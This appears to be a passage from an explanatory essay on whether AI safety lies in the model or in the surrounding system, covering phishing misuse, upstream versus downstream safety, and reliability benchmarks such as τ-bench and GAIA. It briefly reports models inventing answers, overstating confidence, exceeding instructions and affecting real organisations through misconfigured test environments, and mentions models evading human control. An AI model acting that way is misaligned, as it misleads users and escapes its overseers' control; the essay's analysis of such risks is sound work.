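Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the reliability measures, argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that people are often wrong to look for safety in the model itself. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people to a harmful web page. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The model writing it has no access to the page behind the link, so it can't distinguish the request from ordinary office work. To be sure of never writing a phishing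 email, it would have to refuse to write any emails.

They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. For phishing, these are the email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses that companies have been improving for decades. Testing a model before release can give early warning of what criminals will be able to do with it, but it cannot show that nobody will misuse it.

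The argument is strong for misuse, the essay's main subject. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and they accept exceptions, so their position is narrower than the title suggests. They think a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children whatever the context, and that it is sensible to study models directly when people rely too much on them for legal or medical advice.

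A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket statement. It argues that some interventions make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that working out which requires care. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) makes a related distinction between "downstream" safety, which concerns a system in its context of use, such as a car on particular roads, and "upstream" safety, which concerns a model before anyone has chosen a context, including whether it could evade human control.

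The best argument for working upstream, on the model itself, is that a model carries some of its tendencies from one setting to another. A model that invents answers when it has none may do so in an airline's chat window, a lawyer's research tool and a hospital. The harm depends on the setting, but only the developer can retrain the model, and a single correction can reach every customer. The same applies to a tendency to exceed instructions. In 2026, misconfigured test environments let models affect real organisations, so developers cannot rely on the environment to contain a model, even during their own tests.

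The reliability results partly support this argument. Anthropic's models tended to state more realistic confidence than others on both benchmarks, which suggests that calibration carries over from one use to another. But the same agent often scored quite differently on the two benchmarks. All the agents were overconfident on τ-bench, for example, including those whose confidence matched their results well on GAIA. The airline can treat the developer's figures as a reason to try a model, but it has to measure the finished agent on its own requests.

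An operator can also rely less on the model. In the τ-bench tests, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which are among the easiest to prevent from outside the model. A conventional program can calculate the refund from the booking and block any other amount. The database can block access to an account until the customer has passed the identity check. Neither measure would have helped Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer bad advice without moving money or breaking into an account. To catch that, a checker would have to understand both the policy and the reply.
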